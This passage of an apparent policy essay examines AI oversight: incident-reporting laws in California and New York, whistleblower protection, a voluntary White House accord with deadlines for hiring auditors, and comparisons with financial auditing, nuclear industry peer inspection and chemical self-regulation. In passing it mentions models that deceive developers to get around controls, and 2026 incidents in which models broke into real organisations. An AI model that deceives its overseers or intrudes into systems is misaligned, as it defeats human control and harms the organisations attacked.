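Laws can force companies to report what they would rather keep private. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. But California's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure somebody, or in which a catastrophic risk comes about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law probably did not require companies to report most of the 2026 break-ins, because nobody was hurt. A wider definition would have produced more useful warnings, since companies can still learn from small failures.

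Mehta points out that regulators have least control over models that companies use only internally, because most rules take effect when a company releases a product. California has partly closed this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that makes no such assessments has less to report, though it must still explain in its framework how it manages these risks. Mehta also notes that neither of the federal agencies best placed to collect incident reports has the power to demand them.

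Employees are another source of information about risks. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company ignored them. California now forbids developers to punish staff who work on catastrophic risks for reporting that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law protects reports about dangerous decisions even if they break no rule, while a company's own channels for reporting violations often don't cover such decisions. It does not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, although other laws may.

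Governments may also keep what they learn secret. The federal government has a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June 2026. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, urged President Trump to publish the system's rules. Officials have good reason to hide details that could help an attacker. But if the rules are also secret, outsiders can't tell how demanding the review was when a model passes.

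### Who chooses the auditor

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee examine the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord also left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

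The accord contained no dates, but in December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
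| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. According to Stan, no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, which is a sensible priority after the summer's break-ins. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, so it keeps most of its control over its auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors in this position will often tell their clients what they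 want to hear.

Financial auditing offers a less radical remedy than assigning auditors at random. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act required a committee of independent directors to hire a listed company's auditor, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Phillip Lamoreaux tested the effect of inspection in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) by studying foreign companies listed in the United States. Only some countries let the American inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go bankrupt and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

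Countries did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Still, the prospect of inspection seems to have made the auditors stricter, even though the companies kept paying them. Illinois could do something similar by checking a sample of AI audits each year, or a federal law could require such checks. The inspectors would need a standard to check against, and AI auditors, unlike accountants, largely lack one.

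### How nuclear plants policed each other

Trump said the companies that signed the accord would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies that run US nuclear plants have done this for more than 45 years. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It keeps the grades it gives plants from the public, but it has shown them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others.

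The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two a year. This improvement can't all be attributed to INPO, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same period.

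Rees also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. For years, INPO complained about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had shown that it would close a plant.

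The chemical industry tried self-policing without such a threat. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, US chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care. For many years it had no outside checks and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. Some companies may have joined to improve their reputation, without intending to change much.

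In this respect, AI companies are more like chemical companies than nuclear ones, at least in the United States, because no regulator there can shut down a frontier developer for running its tests badly. AI companies also suffer less from one another's accidents than nuclear companies do. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could damage the whole industry's reputation, but the accidents so far have not had that effect. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, only months after disclosing that its models had broken into real organisations.

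Nuclear companies also had less reason to keep secrets from each other. Most sold electricity in separate areas at prices set by state regulators, so a company lost few customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. Reactors changed slowly, which gave inspectors time to learn what good practice looked like. Even so, INPO and the NRC both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

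AI companies could still copy part of the system. Several organisations made similar mistakes when they set up hacking tests in 2026. Visiting engineers from a rival could check a test's internet connections without learning how the host company trains its models. Such checks would probably prevent some accidents. But the visitors are unlikely to persuade the host to postpone a launch, especially if their own employer would then have to postpone one too.

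### Governments that race and governments that don't know

A national law doesn't bind foreign developers. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Americans could lose some or all of their lead, depending on how much the law slows them. If they are six months ahead and a mandatory wait slows them by 20% while their rivals continue as before, the lead would shrink by 2.4 months in a year. That would leave room for a short slowdown, but not an indefinite one. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which might make the lead last longer, while seeking cooperation with it on safety. But a country that loses access to chips may be less willing to cooperate.

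In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of research. Inspectors would track AI chips to check that nobody was cheating. Large collections of chips are fairly easy to find because they need special buildings and a lot of electricity. Research is harder to police, and better training methods could make a fixed limit on computing power less effective. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

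Governments face some of the same pressures as companies. On the day he signed the accord, Trump described AI as a race with China that had no second place, and promised never to stifle the technology's growth. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues report that he wanted little further cooperation while the United States was ahead. A leader who thinks this way may treat a safety rule as a handicap, as a chief executive might. Putting the government in charge would then shift the race from companies to countries.

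Governments also know less than the companies do. According to Duball, House speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier congressional report's recommendations on AI obsolete. Boeing's regulator relied partly on Boeing's own staff because it had too few experts. Political changes can also undo a government's work. Mehta recounts that the Trump administration revoked the previous president's main order on AI safety and redirected the government's AI testing centre towards standards and innovation.

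A government that can't judge a model can still require its developer to provide the evidence. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. Under a similar rule for the most dangerous AI abilities, gaps in the government's knowledge would delay a release instead of allowing a risky one. The rule would sometimes delay useful AI too long, as the current system does with good drugs. Companies would still produce most of the evidence, so the rule would work only if officials could repeat the most important tests.
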